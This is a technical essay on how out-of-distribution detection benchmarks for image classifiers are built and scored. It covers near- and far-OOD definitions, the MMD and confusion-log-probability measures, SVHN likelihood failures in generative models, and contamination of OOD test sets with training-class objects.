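Researchers call an OOD test set near-OOD if its images closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD if they hardly resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual near-OOD example is CIFAR-100 and the usual far-OOD example is SVHN. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that near cases matter more in practice. A medical system will often have to handle patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but will seldom receive images from a completely broken sensor.

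These definitions don't say what kind of resemblance counts. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) mean closeness in class meaning. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç and colleagues (2026) describe near-OOD images as "semantically or visually closer" to the trained classes, so either kind of closeness counts. Images can also be close in the network's own features, which can differ from both. A willow tree has little in common with any CIFAR-10 class, but one network in Winkens's experiments gave a photograph of a willow a higher typicality score than over 99% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The network grouped the willow with the frogs, perhaps because of its green color.

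### Distance between pixels

Liang and colleagues measured similarity directly on the images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This compares how similar images are within each of two sets with how similar they are across the sets. For sets $V$ and $W$ of $m$ images each,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(V,W)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[k(v_i,v_j)+k(w_i,w_j)-2k(v_i,w_j)\big]$$

where $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls, and Liang's group chose it from the median distance between images in the two sets combined. Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 within the first set, 0.6 within the second and 0.4 across them. Then MMD² is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.3, and the MMD is about 0.55. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal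 and the MMD would be close to zero.

To get a test set as close as possible to the training data, Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 held-out classes, which they called CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20. These are the results for a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) trained on CIFAR-80:

| OOD test set | MMD from CIFAR-80 | FPR95, MSP (%) | FPR95, ODIN (%) |
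| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 67.1 | 20.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 72.9 | 22.7 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.12 | 84.9 | 45.9 |
| iSUN, resized | 0.116 | 86.1 | 50.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.095 | 84.4 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 84.1 | 81.1 |

ODIN tends to detect more distant test sets more easily. It cuts FPR95 from 67.1% to 20.9% on cropped LSUN, but only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the held-out classes. However, there are only six test sets, and they fall into three clusters: the cropped sets, the resized sets and CIFAR-20. Within the resized cluster, distance has almost no relation to difficulty.

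The pattern is much weaker for the MSP. It does somewhat better on the cropped sets, but its results on the other four are within two points of each other, and the held-out classes are no harder than resized LSUN. CIFAR-20 stands out only because ODIN hardly improves on the MSP there. Liang's group tuned ODIN separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 of its images. For CIFAR-20, the best temperature was 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged, and the best pixel shift was about a tenth of those for the other photographs, so the tuned ODIN was very close to the MSP.

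ODIN's gains may come largely from differences between image sources, which would also explain its small gain on Ahmed and Courville's held-out classes. But as in their experiment, closeness in meaning could be responsible instead. The DenseNet, which had trained on apples but not red peppers, gave very similar outputs for an image of each.

A more basic limitation of MMD is that, like any symmetric distance, it cannot explain why detection is harder in one direction than the other. The MSP of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 detects CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 89.0%, but the AUROC is only 76.1% when the two datasets are swapped.

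Winkens et al. object to comparing pixels because pixel distance can only recognise nearly identical images. Moving the camera slightly changes many pixels even though the subject stays the same. They also reject an older measure called openness, which compares the number of classes in training and testing but ignores how similar those classes look.

### Confusion between classes

Winkens and colleagues propose a measure called the confusion log probability (CLP), based on how often a classifier mixes up the two datasets even after training on both. They train five 34-layer ResNets on the ID and OOD data together, with the classes of both as possible labels. For a new image $x$, they average the probability that the networks give to each class $k$:

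$$c_k(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\hat p_j(k\mid x)$$

They then add this up over the ID classes $C_{in}$, average over the OOD test images $D$, and take the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{CLP}(D)=\log\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{k\in C_{in}}c_k(x)\Big)$$

If the networks give the OOD images an average of 5% probability of belonging to some ID class, the CLP is log 0.05, or about −3. A CLP closer to zero means the OOD images are more similar to the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 (about 15%), since CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, while oak trees have a CLP of −5.34 (about 0.5%).

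The measure is not symmetric, and it can show variation within a dataset. The ranges below are over individual OOD classes and are listed with the AUROCs of four detectors. One detector uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly the network's features occur together, and the last is Winkens's own.

| ID → OOD | CLP, lowest to highest class | MSP (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Gram matrices (%) | Contrastive training (%) |
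| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

CIFAR-100 is only partly near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network. The confusion probability is about 45% for its nearest class and 0.06% for its farthest class, which is almost as far from CIFAR-10 as the nearest SVHN digit is.

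The Gram-matrix detector ties for first place on SVHN and comes last on both other pairs. The Mahalanobis detector, which used labelled OOD images for tuning, beats the MSP by nine points on SVHN but by less than half a point when the task is to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 classes. A good result on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on near-OOD images.

Contrastive training, which Winkens's group tested, teaches a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. This pushes the network to keep details that it doesn't need for classification. The gain was largest for the nearest images, at 18 AUROC points for those with a CLP between −5 and 0. The willow tree went from the most typical 1% to less typical than 75% of CIFAR-10 test images. But some pickup trucks still looked entirely normal, as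 did a picture of cattle that the network classified as a dog.

*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a fixed CLP cut-off of −6.5 to label dataset pairs. A pair is far-OOD if its whole CLP range is below the cut-off, near-OOD if the whole range is above it, and "near & far" if the range crosses it. By this rule, the values in the table above make CIFAR-10 near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 network. For a CIFAR-10 network, SVHN is far-OOD and CIFAR-100 is "near & far". A CLP of −6.5 corresponds to a confusion probability of about 0.15%, which is not a natural boundary.

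CLP is computed with networks trained on labelled OOD images, so it measures how hard two groups are to separate for a model trained on both. A detector normally hasn't seen the OOD images and may therefore fail on a pair that is very easy to separate by this measure.

### What pre-training did to the near-OOD test

Until 2021, the best AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 with a CIFAR-100 network was about 85%. Fort's group raised it to 96% with a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then trained further on CIFAR-100. These are some of their AUROCs for this pair:

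| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | MSP (%) | Mahalanobis (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-101, wider | 91.6 | 83.7 | 90.1 |
| Vision Transformer, base | 91.0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| Vision Transformer, large | 94.7 | 94.3 | 98.0 |
| Base, stopped early | 88.7 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| Base, pre-trained without labels | 89.0 | 81.3 | 88.8 |

All of these networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, so pre-training alone doesn't explain the result. The wide ResNet classifies about as well as the base transformer but detects CIFAR-10 less well. Pre-training with labels also adds about four points for the Mahalanobis detector, judging by the last two rows, which have nearly the same accuracy.

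Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves, picking out images of CIFAR-10 classes from a mixture of the two datasets, and estimated human performance at 96%. They note that this was easier than the network's task because they had to remember only ten classes rather than 100. Still, the human result suggests that some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous images.

It is less clear how far this counts as detecting the unfamiliar, because ImageNet-21k has plenty of dogs, cats, ships and trucks. The same problem arises with pre-trained networks on ImageNet-OOD. We can't tell from this result how the network would respond to something that was also missing from its pre-training data.

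Fort's group went further by showing the system a few OOD examples. One image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Given only the names of the classes in both datasets, it reached 94.8% without further training on CIFAR images. Both methods require the user to know in advance what kind of OOD images will appear.

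Networks trained on CIFAR alone still perform worse. In a comparison published in November 2025, *RankOOD* (2025) reports average near-OOD AUROCs of 88.0% for CIFAR-10 and 80.3% for CIFAR-100 with the MSP, and 89.8% and 80.2% with RMDS, a later version of the Mahalanobis score. These averages cover more than one near-OOD test set, so they aren't directly comparable with Fort's figures, but the gap is large. Whether CIFAR-10 is a hard test for a CIFAR-100 classifier now depends mostly on the network's pretraining data.

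### SVHN as a test for classifiers

SVHN's classes are about as far in meaning from CIFAR's as those of a photo dataset can be. CIFAR contains no digits, and even the digit closest to CIFAR has a CLP of −7.6. Most detectors built on a CIFAR-10 classifier do well on SVHN, and several exceed 99%.

With a CIFAR-100 classifier, SVHN can be harder to detect than CIFAR-10, even though SVHN is the far-OOD set. In the Outlier Exposure experiments, the MSP of a CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 71.4% on SVHN and 75.4% on CIFAR-10. After Outlier Exposure, the SVHN figure rose to 86.9%, while the CIFAR-10 figure barely changed, at 75.7%. This makes sense if "far" means that the images are easy to separate once a network has been trained to do so. An ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier hasn't been, and it sometimes classifies house numbers with high confidence.

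### Models that prefer house numbers

The failure is much worse for generative models, which learn the distribution of the images rather than their labels and can give each image a density, $p(x)$. An obvious detector flags any image with a low density. This idea dates back to at least 1994 and matches the stricter form of the source definition.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a flow-based generative model. The paper reported the result in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of colour values in the image. Lower numbers mean a higher likelihood.

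| Model trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |

The model gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than the images it had trained on, which is the opposite of what out-of-distribution detection requires. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap comes to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model therefore gave the house numbers a density about 2^3,300 times higher.

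The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so a few odd images weren't responsible. The same thing happened with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. It also happened with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher scores to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet gave higher scores to SVHN than to the kind of images they were trained on. But a model trained on SVHN did not give higher scores to CIFAR-10.

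Hendrycks and colleagues independently found the same failure with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Its AUROC for detecting SVHN was 15.8%, so when an SVHN image was paired with a CIFAR image, the SVHN image had the higher likelihood about 84% of the time.

### Narrower pixel statistics

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause inside Glow. A flow is a reversible network $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length, which should look like draws from a bell curve. The log-density of an image has two parts:

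$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first part measures how ordinary $z$ is, and the second measures how much the network stretches space around the image. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first part, roughly as it should, but its much higher score on the second outweighed this. The second part therefore seemed to be the cause, so they built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models didn't help either. In ordinary Glow, SVHN scored higher throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have solved the problem.

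Their explanation is that SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variation around them. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose a model has correctly learned that its training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-density is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, the log-density averages −0.5 over the training values. It averages −0.125 over values with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, so the model assigns these values a higher density on average, although they come from a different distribution. In an image, small advantages like this can add up over thousands of colour values.

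For images, they approximated the log-density around a shared average image $x_0$ by a quadratic curve. With equal means, the difference in average log-density between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is then about

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\mathrm{SVHN}}-\Sigma_{\mathrm{CIFAR}})\big\}$$

where the $\Sigma$ terms hold the variances and covariances of the pixels. In the constant-stretch Glow, only the variances matter. Summed over all pixels, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, these are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three colour channels and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. The difference becomes

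$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)$$

where $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the bell curve and the $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so training the network differently would not change the sign. SVHN, as they put it, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

They tested the explanation by greying images, which reduces the variance by moving every colour value closer to the middle of its range. Greying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The explanation also correctly predicts the order of likelihoods under a model trained on ImageNet, which has the largest variance of these datasets. That model assigned slightly higher likelihoods to the CIFAR images than to its own training data, and much higher likelihoods to SVHN.

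The derivation covers only the constant-stretch model, and the paper acknowledges that its quadratic approximation is crude. The means aren't quite equal either, differing by up to 38 on the usual 0–255 scale. For ordinary Glow and PixelCNN++, low variance is a plausible but unproven explanation with some experimental support.

### Simplicity and typicality

A related explanation is that house numbers are simpler. Bits per dimension also measures compression, because a model that gives an image 2.4 bits per dimension could, in principle, be used to compress it to about that size. A plain digit on a plain background is easy to compress because most pixels are similar in colour to their neighbours. Images of a single colour are the extreme case, and Nalisnick's group found that they had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

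Simplicity and low variance overlap, but they are different properties. A set of single-colour images, with colours drawn from the whole range, would have high variance at every pixel, yet each image would be trivial to compress.

If the simplicity of the images is the problem, a detector can correct for it by compressing each image with a format such as PNG and subtracting the compressed size from the number of bits the generative model uses. Results for Glow show why this might work. A model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN, about a third of a bit more than the 2.057 used by a model trained on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 images the same comparison gives no difference, because the CIFAR-10 model is the one trained on that dataset. By this measure, SVHN is less familiar to the CIFAR-10 model than CIFAR-10 is. A real detector has no model trained on the OOD images, so it depends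 on the compressor being a good enough substitute. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, since *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) traces misleading results on SVHN to a distribution mismatch.

Another explanation, based on typicality, is that the model's densities may be accurate but a high density may not show that an image is in-distribution. In many dimensions, random draws can almost never land near the point of highest density. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly every draw lands about 55 units away because small deviations in so many directions add up. A point at the centre would therefore be very suspicious, despite its high density. Similarly, a model could give images of house numbers a high density and still almost never generate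 one.

The correction is to flag images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Reversing the score instead would raise the AUROC of PixelCNN++ on SVHN from 15.8% to 84.2%, but lower it on LSUN from 76.4% to 23.6%. A two-sided test can, in principle, detect both datasets. But it has little power to separate OOD images from ID ones when their likelihoods are about the same, as seems to be the case for CIFAR-100, where PixelCNN++ has an AUROC of 52.4%.

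Two other corrections change the training. Nalisnick's group describe work by Choi and Jang, who trained several generative models with an adversarial objective and combined their likelihoods into a different score, instead of just averaging them. Hendrycks and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to PixelCNN++. They penalised the model unless it gave each auxiliary image a clearly lower likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image, by a margin that grows with the number of pixels. These are the AUROCs, with the MSP of a CIFAR-10 classifier for comparison:

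| OOD test set | MSP (%) | PixelCNN++ (%) | PixelCNN++ with Outlier Exposure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 91.8 | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| LSUN | 89.1 | 76.4 | 90.9 |
| Textures | 88.4 | 69.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| Places365 | 87.8 | 74.8 | 89.3 |

SVHN is the easiest of these five test sets for the MSP and by far the hardest for PixelCNN++. The contrast is even greater with Gaussian noise, which PixelCNN++ detects perfectly. A test set is therefore easy or hard only relative to a particular score. The label "far-OOD" is correct in that house numbers are unrelated to CIFAR's subjects, but a likelihood-based score depends largely on how smooth and predictable the pixels are.

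Outlier Exposure corrects much of the failure on SVHN, but not all of it. When the threshold is set to detect 95% of SVHN images, the model still wrongly flags 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 98.8%. AUROC rises by 60 points on SVHN but only 16 on CIFAR-100, so someone who tested the method on SVHN alone would greatly overestimate how much it helps with images closer to CIFAR.

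## CIFAR objects hidden in the test sets

SVHN shows house numbers, so none of its images belong to a CIFAR class. Photographs of scenes are less reliable as OOD images. A street may have a car, which is a CIFAR-10 class, and a bedroom usually has a bed, which is a CIFAR-100 class. An OOD test set is contaminated when it contains images like these, which show a class the model was trained on but are counted as OOD.

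### Two kinds of contamination

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) distinguishes categorical from incidental contamination. Contamination is categorical if the image's class in its source dataset is a trained class or a subtype of one. For example, Tiny ImageNet has a golden retriever class, and dog is a CIFAR-10 class. Contamination is incidental if a trained object appears in an image of something else, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. Removing whole classes eliminates categorical contamination, but finding the incidental kind requires looking at the photographs.

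Both kinds penalise a detector for recognising objects it should recognise. In one of Bitterwolf's examples, a photograph of an empty desert road also shows a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A Vision Transformer confidently recognised the pole, which counted as an error, while a weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection.

Hidden CIFAR objects can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose that 10 of 100 supposedly OOD images show cars, and that each detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The first detector accepts nine of the cars and two of the other 90 images, so its FPR95 is 11%. The second accepts two of the cars and five of the other images, so its FPR95 is 7%. The second detector gets the better score, although it accepts fewer cars and rejects fewer of the other images.

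### Counting the hidden objects

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched the common OOD test sets for CIFAR objects. They first compared the class lists and marked every image in a matching class as in-distribution. For CIFAR-10, the matches in Tiny ImageNet included three kinds of cat and six breeds of dog. They then checked the remaining classes by hand for images that contained a CIFAR object, such as a dog in a bucket. This group is different from the one that built ImageNet-OOD.

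They relabelled these images as ID instead of deleting them. In the resulting benchmark, SC-OOD, a detector has to accept Tiny ImageNet's dogs along with CIFAR's. These are their counts, with the best scores that a perfect detector could expect if nobody corrected the labels (the calculation is below):

| Trained classes | OOD test set | Images showing a trained class | Share (%) | FPR95 of a perfect detector (%) | AUROC of a perfect detector (%) |
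| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 1,305 of 36,500 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 2 of 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 1,207 of 10,000 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 2,727 of 36,500 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 2,429 of 10,000 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 2,502 of 10,000 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 87.5 |

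They found no CIFAR objects in SVHN or in the texture photographs.

Contamination depends on the trained classes as much as on the test set. LSUN is almost clean for CIFAR-10, whose classes are all animals and vehicles, but nearly a quarter of it is contaminated for CIFAR-100, whose classes include beds, chairs, couches, tables and bridges. The objects also seem to be recognisable at CIFAR's resolution. Judging from the paper's accuracy figures, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 classified about 74% of the relabelled LSUN images correctly, compared with 77% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

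The counts also depend on how prominent an object has to be. One of LSUN's ten scenes is bridges, and photographs of bridges often include cars or boats, so a strict search for CIFAR-10 objects would probably find more than two images. But a car in the background may be only a few pixels wide once the photograph is shrunk to 32×32. In the cropped version of LSUN, a random 32×32 patch will often miss the object or show only part of it, so the SC-OOD counts shouldn't be applied to that version without checking the patches.

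Comparing class names is much less work than looking at images, but it can miss most of the overlap. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) compared CIFAR-100 with other datasets using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They removed 42 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, including school buses and bullet trains, because WordNet lists these as kinds of bus and train. At 50 validation images per class, that is 2,100 images, not far from SC-OOD's 2,502. But they found no overlap between LSUN and CIFAR-100, whereas SC-OOD found 2,429 overlapping images. WordNet doesn't list a bedroom as a kind of bed, even though most photographs of bedrooms show a bed. The check should still have caught bridges, which are a class in both datasets. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise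 criticises exact name matching for underestimating the overlap between datasets.

### What a perfect detector would score

Suppose a share $p$ of the OOD test set shows trained classes. A perfect detector, by the class definition, gives every genuinely OOD image a lower score than any ID image. It gives the hidden ID images the same range of scores as the CIFAR test images. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR images then also accepts about 95% of the hidden ones, so

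$$\mathrm{FPR95}\approx 0.95\,p$$

For AUROC, the CIFAR image always wins against a genuinely OOD image and wins half the time against a hidden ID image:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot\tfrac12=1-\frac p2$$

For CIFAR-100 and LSUN, $p$ is 0.243, which gives an FPR95 of about 23% and an AUROC of about 88%. For CIFAR-10 and Places365, the FPR95 is 3.4% and the AUROC is 98%.

Contamination can distort FPR95 much more under the reversed definition used in the Outlier Exposure paper. To catch 95% of the LSUN images, a perfect CIFAR-100 detector has to flag all 7,571 genuine OOD images and 1,929 of the 2,429 hidden ID images. Because it flags 79% of the hidden ID images, it also flags about 79% of the CIFAR-100 test images. With Places365 and CIFAR-10, contamination does not affect this metric, because the detector can miss 5% of the images and only 3.6% are hidden ID images.

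A real detector can beat these figures only by rejecting images that show trained classes. Kim and colleagues cite a published AUROC of 98.2% for the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 against LSUN, about ten points above the ceiling. Even if that detector separated all the genuinely OOD images perfectly, it must also have scored CIFAR-100 images as more in-distribution than LSUN images containing CIFAR-100 objects about 93% of the time, which a detector responding to the objects would not do. When Kim and colleagues resized LSUN with a different method and trained on only 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 51.8%, close to chance.

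A good detector may have little room left to improve on Places365. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 detector with an FPR95 of 4.28% on Places365, less than one point above the 3.4% expected from contamination. Its second-worst FPR95 was 0.82%, on cropped LSUN. Among the 100 Places365 images with the highest scores, a fair number showed horses, cars, dogs, trucks or airplanes, while the 100 with the lowest scores showed no clear CIFAR-10 objects. Many of the detector's worst "errors" on Places365 were therefore correct, and a later detector with an FPR95 of 2% would not necessarily be better.

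Removing the hidden images avoids this problem without requiring a detector to accept dogs from another source. *OpenOOD* (2022), a framework for comparing detectors, removes the images that SC-OOD identified. *OpenOOD v1.5* removes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this procedure.

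For CIFAR-100, the procedure may be incomplete. The original OpenOOD removes 2,502 images from Tiny ImageNet, matching SC-OOD's count, but it removes only 1,305 from Places365, where SC-OOD found 2,727. The smaller number is the count for CIFAR-10, and v1.5 uses the same far-OOD group for both networks. If the removed images are those with CIFAR-10 objects, then between 1,422 and 2,727 images with CIFAR-100 objects remain, depending on how many images contain both. A perfect detector would then still have an FPR95 of about 4% to 7%.

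### Did relabelling cause the collapse?

To support their redesign, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, before and after the change. FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0% for ODIN, from 1.56% to 50.6% for the energy score, and from 0.01% to 68.6% for MCD, a method that trains two classifiers to disagree on extra OOD images. They concluded that existing detectors are extremely sensitive to low-level differences between data sources and ignore what the images show.

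We can test this with a hypothetical detector that only tells the two sources apart. After relabelling, there are 11,207 ID images, so the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. The detector accepts all 10,000 CIFAR images first, then must accept 647 of the 1,207 relabelled ones. It can't distinguish these from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, so it also accepts about 54% of the rest. Its FPR95 would rise from 0% to 54%, much like the results for ODIN and the energy score.

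But the AUROC doesn't fit this explanation. CIFAR images make up 89.2% of the new ID set and would be ranked correctly in every comparison, while the relabelled images would be ranked correctly in half of theirs. That would give an AUROC of 94.6%, but ODIN and the energy score had 88.8% and 90.4%, so something else must have made detection harder.

The paper's appendix shows what else changed. The redesign also replaced the original Tiny ImageNet test images with validation images, which have class labels, and used a smoother method of resizing. These are the FPR95 values after each change, with UDG, the paper's own method, included:

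| Detector | Original test (%) | Validation images (%) | Smoother resizing (%) | Relabelled (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN | 0.46 | 14.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Energy | 1.56 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| MCD | 0.01 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| UDG | 12.3 | 18.3 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

Relabelling added only five to seven points, or about a tenth of the total rise for the three existing detectors, and changed their AUROCs by half a point or less. Most of the drop in performance came before relabelling, and differences in resizing are a more likely cause than hidden cats and dogs. MCD's error rate rose from almost zero to 59.1% just from the switch to validation images, which come from the same collection. The two sets of files may have been prepared differently, or MCD may have overfitted to its extra training images.

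The relabelling step is still informative because only the labels changed between the last two columns. ODIN's AUROC before relabelling was 88.3%. It would have fallen to about 84.2% if ODIN had scored the relabelled images like the rest of Tiny ImageNet, or risen to about 93.6% if ODIN had scored them like CIFAR images. The actual figure was 88.8%, roughly halfway between. The energy score's result was also about halfway. So these detectors responded to what the images showed, but they also treated familiar objects from another source as partly unfamiliar.

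Whether that is a fault depends partly on how similar the images are. Yang, Wang and colleagues call the covariate shift between CIFAR's dogs and Tiny ImageNet's negligible, but their accuracy figures imply that an ordinary ResNet-18 classified only about 72% of the relabelled Tiny ImageNet images correctly, compared with 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. Some of the gap may come from small or partly hidden objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared just the dogs in the two datasets and found that their distances from the class average in the network's features were very different, while their energy scores were much more alike. A detector based on feature distance is therefore more likely to reject Tiny ImageNet's dogs than one based on energy.

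Detectors can still do well on the relabelled test. Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection*, report an FPR95 of 9.7% for CIFAR-10 against relabelled Tiny ImageNet. A detector that separated images only by source dataset would have an FPR95 of 54%, so this one must distinguish the relabelled images from the rest. The method has an advantage because it trains on unlabelled Tiny ImageNet images as well as CIFAR-10.

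### Worse contamination on ImageNet

Far fewer objects count as unfamiliar to a classifier with 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the popular OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, leaving out unclear cases. In a subset of Places365, 59.5% of the images showed an ImageNet class, although its compilers had chosen 50 categories they believed were absent from ImageNet. The share was 57.0% for a set of plant, animal and fungus species and 25.6% for a set of textures, where stripes in a photograph might belong to a zebra. It was 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for a set of plants.

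These percentages aren't directly comparable with SC-OOD's. Bitterwolf's group counted any visible object from a training class, even in the background, and the photographs were much larger than CIFAR's. But the audit does show that choosing supposedly different classes for a test set does little to keep objects from the training classes out of its images.

Contamination also hid differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a Vision Transformer fell by 19.6 points with the MSP and by 26.3 with the Mahalanobis score. On the species images, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points. The Mahalanobis score, the better detector, improved more in both cases, as the car example would suggest. They then built a new dataset, NINCO, from 5,879 images they had individually checked for ImageNet objects.

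The ceiling calculation is less useful for the Places subset. With 59.5% contamination, a perfect detector should have an FPR95 of about 57% and an AUROC of about 70%. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report a best FPR95 of 25.3% and a best AUROC of 94.6% on the full subset. If the audited sample is representative, the detector with the best FPR95 rejected more than half of the images in which Bitterwolf's group had found a trained object. It may have been responding to the whole scene rather than to small objects in the background, or to the images' different source, but we can't tell which from these scores alone.

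ID test sets contain errors too. Rozumnyi's group examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled as an electric ray. A detector that flags the barb as OOD is right, but an ordinary test counts this as a false alarm. The effect on FPR95 is small, because these images make up only 1.3% of the validation set and the threshold is set to reject 5% of ID images.

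### When the "unseen" class was in the training data

The reverse mistake is to train on a class and then test the detector as if that class were new. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this in a test using scanned documents. The OOD class was memos, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector had also used them as examples of ID documents. Its AUROC for detecting memos was 32.6%, well below chance.

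The AUROC was below 50% because the detector scored memos as even more typical than the held-out ID documents. If the memos had looked like other ID documents, it would have been about 50%, the value the ceiling formula gives when the whole OOD set is contaminated. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. A plain Mahalanobis detector improved from 55.5% to 93.7%.

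Balachandran also made the mistake deliberately with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer for each. In 20 tests, the supposed OOD images came from classes used as ID data to fit the detector. Another 20 matching tests used the same networks but fitted the detector only to the other classes. The better of two standard detectors had AUROCs of 25% to 78% in the first group and 81% to 100% in the second. In both groups, the networks had trained on all the classes, so the difference came from the data used to fit the detector.

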